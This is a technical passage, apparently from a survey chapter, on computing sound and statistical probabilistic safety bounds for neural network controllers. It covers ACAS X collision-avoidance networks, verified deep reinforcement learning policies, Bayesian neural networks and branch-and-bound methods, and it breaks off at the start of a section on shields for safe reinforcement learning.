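A collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb, descend or turn if a collision seems imminent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS X, an international standard that bases its decisions on a large numeric table. For each situation, the table gives every available manoeuvre a score, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Its designers computed these scores by solving a Markov decision process (MDP). The table takes up a lot of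 memory, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. The networks need a thousandth of the storage and performed about as well in simulation, but simulations can't cover every situation.

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) found a way to bound the collision risk of such networks. Their paper, *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, appeared in *Machine Learning* in 2023 and uses open-source networks loosely modelled on the part of ACAS X that gives vertical advice. The invariant is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time, which would be a near mid-air collision.

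Each network has four inputs: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, and the time until they are within 500 feet horizontally, which is at most 40 seconds. It outputs a score for each of nine advisories, which range from "clear of conflict" to a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute. The system issues the advisory with the highest score. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

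The model of the aircraft's motion is probabilistic. Every second, the intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, downwards at g/8 or not at all, with equal probability. The pilot who receives the advice reacts a second late. After any advisory except "clear of conflict", there is a 20% chance each second that the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction.

### Why a plain reachability proof fails

A reachability proof computes a set that contains every state the system could enter. If that set contains no near collision, the invariant holds with certainty. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved two experimental systems safe in this way, one giving vertical advice and the other horizontal.

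Such proofs depend heavily on assumptions about how the aircraft can move. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that earlier work had proved a vertical system correct in some special cases and disproved it in others. Katz and colleagues argue that as the assumptions about acceleration are relaxed, some sequence of accelerations will probably cause a collision.

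In their model, for example, the pilot could accelerate the wrong way for 20 seconds in a row, with a probability of 0.2^20, or about 1 in 100 trillion. But a reachability analysis determines only whether a near collision is possible. If this sequence leads to one, the analysis classifies the network as "unsafe", just as it would a network that steered into the intruder every time.

### From cells to an upper bound

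Katz and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on the probability of a near collision. They first divide the input space into boxes, called cells. One cell might contain every situation in which the intruder is 600 to 700 feet below and the other inputs also lie in narrow ranges.

A network verifier then finds every advisory that the network could issue for inputs in the cell. The team used ReluVal, which builds on the interval method from the first section. Suppose that for all inputs in a cell, the score for "climb" lies in [5, 7], the score for "descend" in [6, 8] and every other score in [1, 4]. Then only "climb" or "descend" can have the highest score. The intervals may be wider than the true score ranges, so the network might issue only one of the two.

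The cells become the states of an MDP, and the possible advisories become its actions. The network's choice at each point is fixed, but the analysis does not track where in the cell the aircraft is, so it assumes the worst of the possible advisories. It is just as pessimistic about movement. Each acceleration takes the points in a cell to a region that may overlap several other cells, and the analysis assumes that the aircraft ends up in the most dangerous of them. The bound for a cell c is therefore

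P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′),

where a is a possible advisory, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th combination of accelerations, and the inner maximum is over all cells c′ that this combination could lead to. Any cell that overlaps the near-collision region has P(c) = 1. Because every approximation can only raise the result, the bound is sound for this model.

Suppose a cell allows both "climb" and "descend". To keep the arithmetic short, let the intruder's vertical speed be constant, so that only the three possible accelerations of the advised aircraft matter. They have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After "descend", the first one leads to a region that overlaps cells with bounds of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, so the analysis uses 0.12. If the worst cells for the other two accelerations have bounds of 0.10 and 0.05, the risk of "descend" is

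0.5·0.12 + 0.3·0.10 + 0.2·0.05 = 0.10.

If the same calculation gives 0.02 for "climb", the bound for the cell is the larger figure, 0.10, even if the network issues "descend" only in one small corner of the cell.

Splitting the cell in two can lower the bound in two ways. If the verifier finds that the network always issues "climb" in the upper half, the bound there falls to 0.02. In the lower half, "descend" may still be possible, but a smaller cell leads to smaller regions. If the first region no longer touches the cell with a bound of 0.12, the risk of "descend" falls to 0.08.

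### Splitting only where it helps

Splitting every cell down to the smallest size would take too long, so Katz and colleagues split adaptively. They start with a single cell covering the whole input space and split any cell in which the verifier finds more than one advisory, until the cells reach a minimum size. Large cells remain where the network issues only one advisory.

To reduce calls to the verifier, the software first runs the network at the corners of each cell. If the corners give different advisories, it splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions along which the advisories differ. On the full problem, this method took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds for splitting along every dimension and an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of the smallest cells.

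This first stage is not enough because it does not account for the error that comes from movement. If cells are 100 feet tall, the analysis can wrongly shift the aircraft towards danger by up to 100 feet every second, or up to 4,000 feet over 40 seconds. In a smaller test problem, with the intruder always descending at 90 feet per second, the first stage alone gave a bound of 1.

The method therefore also splits cells while computing the probabilities. It compares the bounds of all the cells that one combination of accelerations could lead to, and splits the current cell if those bounds differ by more than a threshold. In the worked example, the bounds range from 0.04 to 0.12, a difference of 0.08. A second threshold applies to the difference in risk between advisories, which is also 0.08 in the example. The table gives the results for the test problem, where the bound is for the worst situation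 at 40 seconds.

| Splitting during the computation | Cells | Time (seconds) | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Movement threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Movement threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Movement threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Both thresholds 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

A uniform grid would have needed 236 million cells. The second threshold quadrupled the running time but lowered the bound by only 12%, possibly because the first stage had already removed most of the error from uncertain advisories.

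Solving the full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The result guarantees that the probability of a near collision is below 0.0605 from any situation 40 seconds ahead. The worst case occurs when both aircraft are descending steeply, one of them at nearly 100 feet per second, the fastest rate in the model. When both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

The team also ran 1,000 simulations from each of several starting points. The simulated risks were lower than the bounds but followed the same pattern, so the bounds are probably not far above the true values. Simulations take much less computation, but they only estimate the risk from the starting points tested, while the bounds cover all starting points. The analysis also exposed an error in how the team had generated the networks, which they say would have been easy to overlook.

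The 6% risk applies to the worst encounter, in which the two aircraft are certain to pass within 500 feet horizontally. Air traffic control prevents most such encounters. Katz, Moss and colleagues put the current rate of mid-air collisions for passenger and cargo jets at about one per 650 million flight hours. To compare the bound with this rate, an analyst would need to know how often each kind of encounter happens and how often a near collision becomes a real one.

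### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

The collision-avoidance analysis covers the whole state space, but many controllers only start from a small part of it. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bacci and Parker analyze a controller's behavior from a set of initial states over a fixed number of steps. Their controllers are trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

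The MOSAIC algorithm divides each abstract state into parts where the network always picks the same action, and each part becomes a choice in an MDP. The randomness comes from faulty hardware. In the experiments, every action had a 20% chance of running twice. PRISM then computes an upper bound on the probability of failure for each region of initial states. If the bound for a region is too high, MOSAIC splits the region and repeats the analysis. It ends with a map of the initial states from which the controller is safe enough.

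Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. For some of the pendulum's starting regions, the bound on the probability of failure within seven steps was zero. The pendulum model had up to 160,000 states, rising to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, and the analysis took about 50 minutes. The cart model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes.

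MOSAIC requires a network that always picks the same action in the same state. Some networks output a probability for each action and sample an action from those probabilities, which can, for example, make them less predictable to an opponent. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the approach to these networks. It uses an interval MDP because the probabilities can vary across an abstract state.

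The method finds the intervals by computing bounds on the network's score for each action and converting them to probabilities. Suppose there are two actions, and the first has a score in [1, 2] and the second a score in [0, 1]. The first action is least likely when both scores are 1, which gives it a probability of 0.5. It is most likely when the scores are 2 and 0, which gives e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. Its interval is therefore [0.5, 0.88]. If the width of 0.38 exceeds a chosen limit, the method splits the abstract state.

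They tried the method on three problems, in which the controller has to keep a ball bouncing, stop a car from hitting the car in front, or keep a pendulum close enough to upright to recover. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The table shows some of the results, and those for the ball are from the larger of two starting regions.

| Problem | Steps | Shape of abstract states | Merging | States | Upper bound | Minutes |
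| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | 20 | Rectangles | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | 20 | Octagons | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Car | 7 | Rectangles | Yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 |
| Car | 7 | Octagons | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | Yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

Merging replaces a new abstract state with an earlier one that contains it, which saves time but can loosen the bound. Octagons limit individual variables and also their sums and differences. All three rows for the ball describe the same controller, whose true failure probability is zero. The bound of 0.63 is therefore due only to the coarseness of the abstraction, and an engineer who saw only that bound might have rejected a safe controller.

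The horizons are short because the method typically could not check longer ones within three hours. Most of that time went into building the interval MDP rather than solving it.

### Why each extra input costs so much

The number of cells grows in the same way as the number of states in model checking. If an analyst divides the range of each input into 256 parts, every extra input multiplies the number of cells by 256. Adaptive splitting avoids most of these cells when the network gives the same advisory over large areas, but Katz and colleagues note that the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. Checking every corner of a cell also becomes impractical, because a cell has 16 corners with four inputs and over a million with twenty.

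The full problem had one more input than the test problem because it let the intruder's vertical speed vary. In the paper's reported results, this raised the time for the first stage of splitting from 5.5 to 656 seconds. The rest of the analysis went from under two hours on five cores to about ten days on nine slower ones.

The designers of ACAS X had the same difficulty when they computed the original table. Katz, Moss and colleagues explain that the designers kept the table manageable by summarizing the horizontal geometry in one number, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A camera image has no such summary, and Katz and colleagues say that their method will not scale well to images.

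Network size also limits verification. Even a network with few inputs may have too many neurons for the verifier to determine its possible actions in a reasonable time. Existing verifiers work best on small networks with simple architectures.

### Larger networks and other routes

Verifiers have analyzed somewhat larger collision-avoidance networks when checking one decision at a time. A standard benchmark has 45 networks for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) computed sound bounds on the share of inputs for which three of these networks break a safety rule. The bounds were less than 0.7% apart within an hour, while an exact calculation took at least four hours. On the same benchmark, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull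 Generation* (2026) mostly obtained tighter bounds than an earlier tool, ProbStar, in a similar time. Neither result bounds the risk over a whole encounter, because one bad advisory may be harmless and a series of reasonable ones may still end in a collision.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls scalability the dominant bottleneck in verifying whole runs. It also notes that there are no standard benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare how large a problem each method can handle.

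One way to verify larger systems is to accept a statistical guarantee. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) do this in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. The set of possible memories is hard to compute, so they run the network and sample the memories that occur. They then estimate the probability of a violation, with a stated error and confidence.

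Another way is to store the abstraction more compactly. Suppose a system has two variables with 100 possible values each. An interval MDP may need 10,000 intervals for every state and action, one for each pair of next values. If the two variables change independently given the current state and action, 200 intervals are enough. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) uses this kind of independence to design controllers. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to abstractions built from data.

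*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network as a certificate instead of building an MDP. The certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. Suppose this number is never negative, starts at 1 or less, never rises on average from one step to the next, and is at least 1,000,000 in every unsafe state. The probability of reaching an unsafe state is then at most one in a million, since any higher probability would raise the average above 1.

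A verifier still has to check these conditions over the whole state space, which is difficult when the function is this steep. Taking its logarithm reduces the peak from 1,000,000 to about 14. Badings and colleagues could consistently verify that a controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states with probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

### What the guarantee takes on trust

The bound of 0.0605 depends on the accuracy of the model of how the aircraft move. For example, the probability of 1 in 100 trillion for 20 seconds of wrong responses assumes that the pilot's errors are independent from one second to the next. But a pilot who has decided to ignore the advice will do so for the whole encounter. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which one crew followed an air traffic controller's instructions that conflicted with their collision-avoidance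 system. If one pilot in 100 ignored the system's advice throughout an encounter, the true risk could exceed the bound even if the proof were correct.

The intruder's movements raise the same problem. Going from level flight to a descent of about 2,400 feet per minute takes ten seconds at g/8. In the model, the intruder accelerates downwards for ten straight seconds with probability (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. Pilots routinely start descents like this. Adding the intruder's previous acceleration to the state would let the model represent such manoeuvres, but could triple the number of cells.

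The model also assumes that the network receives exact altitudes and speeds and that there is only one intruder. It further assumes that the time to loss of horizontal separation falls by one second every second, so neither aircraft can turn away. Katz and colleagues describe their model of the pilot's response as conservative and plan to test others.

Such assumptions are common in this field. Marzari and colleagues observe that most verification methods need known or accurately approximated dynamics. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete abstraction can faithfully represent the environment. This objection applies only partly to the cells in the collision-avoidance analysis, because they over-approximate the model's continuous motion.

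Aviation has unusually good data for modelling encounters between aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe statistical encounter models based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Using these models to set the probabilities would make the assumptions more realistic, though the final guarantee would then be statistical.

An analyst who doesn't trust the exact probabilities could replace them with intervals, as in the delivery robot example. The guarantee would then hold for a range of pilots and intruders, but the bound would be higher. If every interval were widened to [0, 1], the analysis would again be a plain reachability proof, with a bound of 1 whenever a near collision is possible.

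## A network whose weights are random

The collision-avoidance networks had fixed weights, so a given input always produced the same advisory, and all the randomness came from the pilots and the aircraft. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights are also random. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight. Bayesian training starts from a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and uses the training data to turn it into a second distribution, called the posterior. If the data leave a weight uncertain, its distribution stays wide. Networks drawn from the posterior then tend to give different outputs for unfamiliar inputs, and a developer can treat those differences as a warning.

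The exact posterior of a realistic network is too complicated to compute, so developers approximate it. Variational inference usually gives each weight its own normal distribution and adjusts the means and standard deviations during training. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the posterior with a finite list of weight settings. A safety guarantee has to cover the approximation, because the network uses it to make predictions.

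### Probabilistic safety

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, developed a way to bound the probability that such a network keeps an invariant over a whole region of inputs. They define probabilistic safety as

P_safe(T, S) = Prob_w( f_w(x) ∈ S for every x in T ),

where T is the region of inputs, S is the set of safe outputs and f_w is the network with weights w. For an image classifier, T might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and S every output that leaves the classification unchanged. The definition needs no assumption about how often each input occurs, so it also covers an adversary who searches T for the worst one.

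The requirement is strict because "for every x" is inside the probability. Suppose the posterior consists of ten equally likely networks, each failing at a different input in T. At least nine of the ten are right at any single input, but P_safe is zero because no network is right at every input.

The practical meaning of P_safe depends on how often the system draws its weights. If it draws them once, P_safe is the probability that the deployed network is safe for every input in T, however long it runs. If it draws new weights for every prediction, a P_safe of 0.97 guarantees only a probability of about 0.048 (0.97^100) that 100 predictions in a row are all safe.

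### Adding up boxes of weights

Wicker and colleagues translate the question about outputs into one about weights. Some weight settings give a network that is safe on all of T, and P_safe is the posterior probability of that set. Nobody can compute the set exactly, but the following procedure finds parts of it:

1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary by a chosen margin, which is larger for weights whose distribution is wider.
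3. Propagate the box of weights and the region of inputs through the network together, to get an interval for every output.
4. Keep the box if these intervals lie entirely inside S.

After many draws, the algorithm adds up the posterior probability of the boxes it has kept. Every weight setting in those boxes is safe for every input in T, so the total cannot exceed P_safe. The total is usually lower, because some safe settings lie outside all the boxes and some boxes that contain only safe settings fail the check in step 4.

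Step 3 extends the interval method from the first section, where the weights were fixed. Each layer now multiplies one interval by another, and the smallest and largest products always occur at the intervals' endpoints. For a weight in [−0.5, 1] and an input in [2, 3], the endpoint products are −1, −1.5, 2 and 3, so the product lies in [−1.5, 3]. The algorithm adds up these intervals for each neuron, applies the activation function and moves on to the next layer. A more precise version bounds each neuron with linear functions of the inputs and weights instead of constants. Its running time grows quadratically with the number of layers, while that of the plain interval method grows linearly.

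Although the procedure draws weights at random, the bound it produces is sound, not statistical. The draws only determine which boxes the algorithm tries, so unlucky draws make the bound looser but cannot make it false.

### An example with one weight

The smallest possible network, y = w·x, serves as an example. The weight w has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the input x can be any value in [0.9, 1.1], and the output is safe if it is at most 1.5.

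The box of weights from 0.6 to 1.3 is safe, because the largest output it allows is 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43. The box runs from 2 standard deviations below the mean to 1.5 above, and a normally distributed weight falls in that range with probability 0.9104. This box alone therefore proves that P_safe is at least 0.9104.

An upper bound on P_safe comes from boxes in which every weight setting is unsafe. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) added this half of the method. For weights from 1.4 to 1.8 and any x in [0.9, 1.1], the output lies in [1.26, 1.98], which includes both safe and unsafe values. But a network is unsafe if it fails on even one input, so the check can use a single x. At x = 1.1 the output lies in [1.54, 1.98], all above 1.5. The box has a probability of 0.0227, so P_safe is at most 1 − 0.0227 = 0.9773.

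The bad input is harder to guess for a real network, so step 3 of the upper-bound algorithm uses an adversarial attack (a search for the input in T that does the most damage) to pick an input for each box. A poor choice again only makes the bound less precise, since any input that makes the entire box fail is a valid proof.

This example is simple enough to solve exactly. The worst input is always 1.1, so the network is safe whenever w is at most 1.5/1.1 ≈ 1.364, which happens with probability 0.9655. This value lies between the bounds of 0.9104 and 0.9773, which are far apart because the analysis has not yet classified weights below 0.6, between 1.3 and 1.4, or above 1.8. Adding two more safe boxes, [0.2, 0.6] and [1.3, 1.35], raises the lower bound to 0.9599.

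If the boxes overlap, adding their probabilities counts some weights twice. For example, [0.6, 1.2] and [1.0, 1.3] are both safe and have probabilities of 0.819 and 0.433, which add up to more than 1. Subtracting the 0.341 they share gives 0.910. In 2020 the team merged overlapping boxes, and in 2023 it used the Bonferroni inequalities, which bound the probability of a union from the probabilities of the overlaps. Merging needs care when there is more than one weight, because the smallest box around two overlapping boxes can have corners that neither of them covers, and nobody has proved those corners safe.

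### When the system averages its predictions

Most Bayesian networks average their outputs over the posterior and choose the class with the highest average probability, rather than acting on a single draw. Wicker and colleagues call a decision robust if this choice stays in the safe set for every input in T, and they bound the average with the same boxes. The boxes need not be safe or unsafe here. Each box contributes its probability times the worst output it allows, and the weights outside all boxes contribute the worst possible output.

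Suppose three boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the probability they give to the correct class is at least 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The remaining weights have a probability of 0.1 and might give the correct class no chance at all. The average is then at least

0.5·0.9 + 0.3·0.8 + 0.1·0.6 + 0.1·0 = 0.75.

Since this is above one half, the network cannot predict any other class anywhere in T. The reverse calculation, with the best outputs, gives an upper bound. A low upper bound for every class proves that the network remains uncertain, as it should be for an input that belongs to none of the classes.

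*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021), which presents a framework for verifying probabilistic specifications, also bounds averages of this kind. According to Wicker and colleagues, the framework applies only if each weight's distribution is clipped to a finite range. A normal distribution is unbounded, so a developer whose network has normally distributed weights must deploy the clipped version to get this guarantee.

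Clipping the weight distribution can also make a probabilistic guarantee certain. Wicker and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues for networks that act as controllers. It searches for safe sets of weights and then changes the posterior so that only those weights can occur. In the one-weight example, a system that redraws w whenever it falls outside [0.6, 1.3] discards about 9% of draws and can never produce an output above 1.43. The resulting distribution differs from the one that training produced, so its accuracy and uncertainty estimates must be tested again.

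### What the experiments found

In 2020 Wicker and colleagues tested their lower bound on a collision-avoidance network that gives vertical advice. The network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons and about 7,000 weights, and it was right on 91% of its test data. They checked four properties, each for a particular region of encounters.

| Property in the region | Bound with intervals | Seconds | Bound with linear functions | Seconds |
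| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always advises the descent | 0.9739 | 136 | 0.9798 | 723 |
| Always advises the climb | 0.9701 | 117 | 0.9867 | 628 |
| Never advises the descent | 0.9999 | 26 | 0.9999 | 139 |
| Never advises the climb | 0.9999 | 26 | 0.9999 | 148 |

The linear version took about five times as long. For the climb, it more than halved the probability left unproved, from 0.030 to 0.013.

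The same paper reports results for much larger networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the bound exceeded 0.9 on more than half of 100 test images. With 512 neurons per layer, or roughly 670,000 parameters, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. But each pixel could change by only 0.001 for the two-layer networks, compared with 0.025 for those with one layer. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file.

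The 2023 paper covers a whole collision-avoidance system that advises turns. It consists of 40 Bayesian networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 neurons. The team divided the input space into 1.8 million cells and computed both bounds for each cell, which took 61 hours on parallel hardware. They called a cell safe if P_safe was certain to exceed 0.98 and unsafe if it was certain to be below 0.05. About 74% of the cells were safe, 21% were unsafe and 6% remained undecided.

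The system's accuracy was 92%, so Wicker and colleagues conclude that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. Strong turns had the lowest share of cells certified safe, a little over half, perhaps because the training data contained fewer examples of them. Unlike the analysis of the fixed-weight networks, these figures describe single decisions and do not bound the risk over an encounter.

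The hardest test used colour photographs of two kinds of German traffic sign and a network with 471,000 parameters. Each colour value could change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. The team certified the decision on 53.8% of 250 test images, taking about 34 seconds per image. It also certified that the network was uncertain on 398 of 400 images of random noise.

To get these certificates, the team trained the network with a method that rewards robustness, which lowered its accuracy on the test images to 72%. Ordinary training reached 98%, but the team could not certify any images for the resulting network. Wicker and colleagues accept that 72% is too low for deployment and hope that better training methods for Bayesian networks will close the gap.

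### Why the bounds loosen as networks grow

A useful box has to contain a large share of the posterior probability and still pass the safety check. Meeting both requirements becomes harder as the number of weights grows.

If the weights are independent, the probability that they all fall inside a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls inside its own interval. A normally distributed weight stays within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean 98.76% of the time. For 1,000 weights, the probability that all of them stay within that range is 0.9876^1000, or about 4 in a million. To hold 95% of the probability, a box for 1,000 weights must extend about 4 standard deviations on each side of the mean, and a box for a million weights must extend about 5.5.

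Boxes that wide are hard to prove safe because the check has to allow for every weight taking its worst value at once. Suppose a neuron adds 100 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight has a standard deviation of 0.1. The weighted sum then has a standard deviation of 1, because most of the variations cancel. But a box that extends 4 standard deviations for each weight lets all the weights move by 0.4 in the same direction, so the interval for the sum extends 40 on either side of its mean. The proof has to cover that whole interval, although nearly all of the box's probability lies near the middle.

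Depth makes this worse because each layer multiplies the intervals from the previous one by new intervals. If a signal of 1 passes through five weights, each between 0.8 and 1.2, the result can be anywhere from 0.33 to 2.49. In real networks, the bounds also lose precision at every activation function. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues found that the gap between the region they could prove safe and the region they could prove unsafe widened with both width and depth. Extra layers mostly weakened the proofs of unsafety.

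Smaller boxes would fix the precision problem, as they did in the one-weight example, but far too many would be needed. Halving the range of each weight produces 2^7000 boxes for the vertical collision-avoidance network. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the number of boxes must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons to keep the same precision.

This arithmetic also raises a doubt about the 2023 results. For the turn-advice system, the paper reports five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations, and networks of about 5,000 parameters each. Even if each network had only 1,000 independent normal weights, five such boxes would together hold at most about 2 in 100,000 of the probability, so by the paper's own formula they cannot prove a P_safe above 0.98. The stated settings for the digit and traffic-sign networks have the same problem. Either the experiments used other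 settings or the software calculated the probabilities differently. This affects the reported percentages but not the proof of the method. The code is public, so an independent rerun could settle the question.

Networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoid the problem because their posterior is a finite list of weight settings. Each box shrinks to a single setting, and the lower bound is the share of the list that passes the check. This was also faster for the collision-avoidance networks, taking 0.07 seconds instead of 0.54. The guarantee applies to the list, and holds for the ideal posterior only to the extent that the list represents it.

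A statistical guarantee does not require boxes of weights. An engineer can draw weight settings from the posterior and use an ordinary verifier to check each resulting network on all of T, counting any inconclusive check as a failure. If 3,000 drawn networks all pass, the rule of three gives a P_safe above 0.999 with 95% confidence. If about 9,200 all pass, the confidence rises to 99.99%. The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of weights, although each check takes longer for a larger network.

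Wicker and colleagues argue that statistical bounds may not be enough where safety is critical. This objection is fair at 95% confidence but weaker at 99.99%, especially when the sound alternative can only prove a much lower P_safe or proves nothing.

### Random inputs and fixed weights

Adding up proved boxes also works when the weights are fixed and the inputs are random. In the example, the weight is now 1.1 and x is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Inputs from 0.6 to 1.3 give outputs of at most 1.43, and inputs from 1.4 to 1.8 give outputs of at least 1.54. The probability of a safe output therefore lies between 0.9104 and 0.9773, as before. There is no longer any need to search for a bad input, because every input in the second box gives an unsafe output.

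This version suits sensor noise, whose distribution an engineer may know. A network usually has far fewer inputs than weights, so the methods have fewer dimensions to divide. They differ mainly in how they divide them.

The simplest choice is a grid of equal cells. Probabilistic abstract interpretation carries each cell's probability through the network, along with the set of values the cell can reach. A cell is difficult to handle when some of its outputs are safe and others are unsafe. Suppose such a cell has probability 0.2 and half of its output interval is safe. A sound analysis must leave the whole 0.2 undecided. Assigning 0.1 to safe and 0.1 to unsafe may give a good estimate, but not a bound, because nearly all of the cell's probability could lie in either part.

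A grid with ten divisions per input has 100,000 cells for five inputs and 10^784 for an MNIST image. Work from March 2026 uses clusters as well as grids. Clusters can follow the regions where most of the probability lies, but bounds based on them are sound only if the analysis treats everything outside the clusters as undecided. Interval belief structures, which attach probabilities to intervals instead of single values, keep the undecided part explicit. A June 2026 proposal to use them was published without an implementation, so it offered no evidence of how fast the method runs or how large a network it can handle.

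Cells of unequal size can leave much less probability undecided than a uniform grid. In the example with random inputs, cells of width 0.1 leave the range from 1.3 to 1.4 undecided, which has a probability of 0.044. If the analysis instead cuts at 1.36 and 1.37, everything below 1.36 is safe, everything above 1.37 is unsafe, and the undecided range between them has a probability of only 0.004. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* presents a way to find such cuts when the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is unknown.

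The software runs the network on sample inputs, favouring those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree, a model that divides a space into boxes, so that the box edges roughly follow the boundary between safe and unsafe regions. A verifier based on linear bounds classifies each box as safe, unsafe or undecided, and the software splits the undecided box with the highest probability. It repeats this until the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold.

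As with the boxes of weights, sampling only guides the search, so the final bounds are sound. The developers report that the method runs up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound, which splits a problem and bounds each part. They tested it on collision-avoidance networks and a rocket-landing controller, which have few inputs. For images, the boundary can run through so many dimensions that the method needs too many boxes, even when they are well placed.

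### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) divides the behaviour of individual neurons into cases instead of dividing the input space. A ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, is a straight line on either side of zero, so an analysis that treats the two sides separately doesn't need to approximate that neuron.

For example, let x be equally likely to take any value in [−3, 3], and let the network compute y = 1 − ReLU(x), which should be positive. Before any split, the analysis replaces the ReLU with two lines that enclose it, 0 below and (x + 3)/2 above. With these lines, it can prove that y is positive only when x is below −1, and it cannot rule out a positive y for any x. The probability that y is positive is therefore bounded between 1/3 and 1.

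We can now split on the sign of x. When x is negative, which has probability 1/2, y is 1. Otherwise y is 1 − x, which is positive when x is below 1, and these values of x add a probability of 1/6. The total is exactly 2/3. A larger network needs a split for each neuron whose sign is uncertain, and each split can double the number of cases. The method therefore starts with the case that has the widest gap between its bounds and stops as soon as it can decide whether the total exceeds the required probability.

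Wang and Tsiotras compared their method, BaB-prob, with the earlier input-splitting method from *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. For each problem, the verifier had two minutes to decide whether a network would keep its property with probability at least 0.95 when random noise disturbed the input. The table gives the share of problems each method decided, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob.

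| Problem | Inputs | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Control tasks | 2–5 | 92% | 100% |
| Text classification (SafeNLP) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% |
| Colour images (CIFAR-10), 4 convolutional layers | 3,072 | 0% | 33% |

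Splitting inputs can still be better when a network has only a few, as in collision avoidance. With 30 inputs or more, splitting neurons did better throughout the table, though both methods decided fewer problems as the networks became deeper.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that BaB-prob is sound and that, for ReLU networks, it always reaches an answer given enough time. The proof assumes that the software calculates the probability of each case exactly. Exact calculation is slow for a normal distribution in hundreds of dimensions, so in the experiments they estimated these probabilities from random samples. The results in the table are therefore statistical guarantees, with confidence above 99.99% for nearly all problems.

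Plain testing can often give that kind of guarantee with much less effort. If the property holds for all 180 randomly disturbed inputs in a test, we can be 99.99% confident that it holds with probability above 0.95, regardless of the network's size or design. Testing needs more samples when the true probability is close to 0.95. But splitting neurons gives a stronger kind of guarantee than testing only if the software also calculates the probabilities with sound bounds.

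## A reinforcement-learning agent with a shield

The networks in the last three sections were analysed after training, but a reinforcement-learning agent can break an invariant during training because it learns by trial and error. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain that such an agent must balance exploration (trying new actions to gather information) with exploitation (using the best actions found so far). Exploration usually involves choosing some actions at random, and a single random move near a cliff may be enough to make the agent fall. An agent that moves at random in 5% of its steps has a 64% chance of making at least one random move in any 20 steps.

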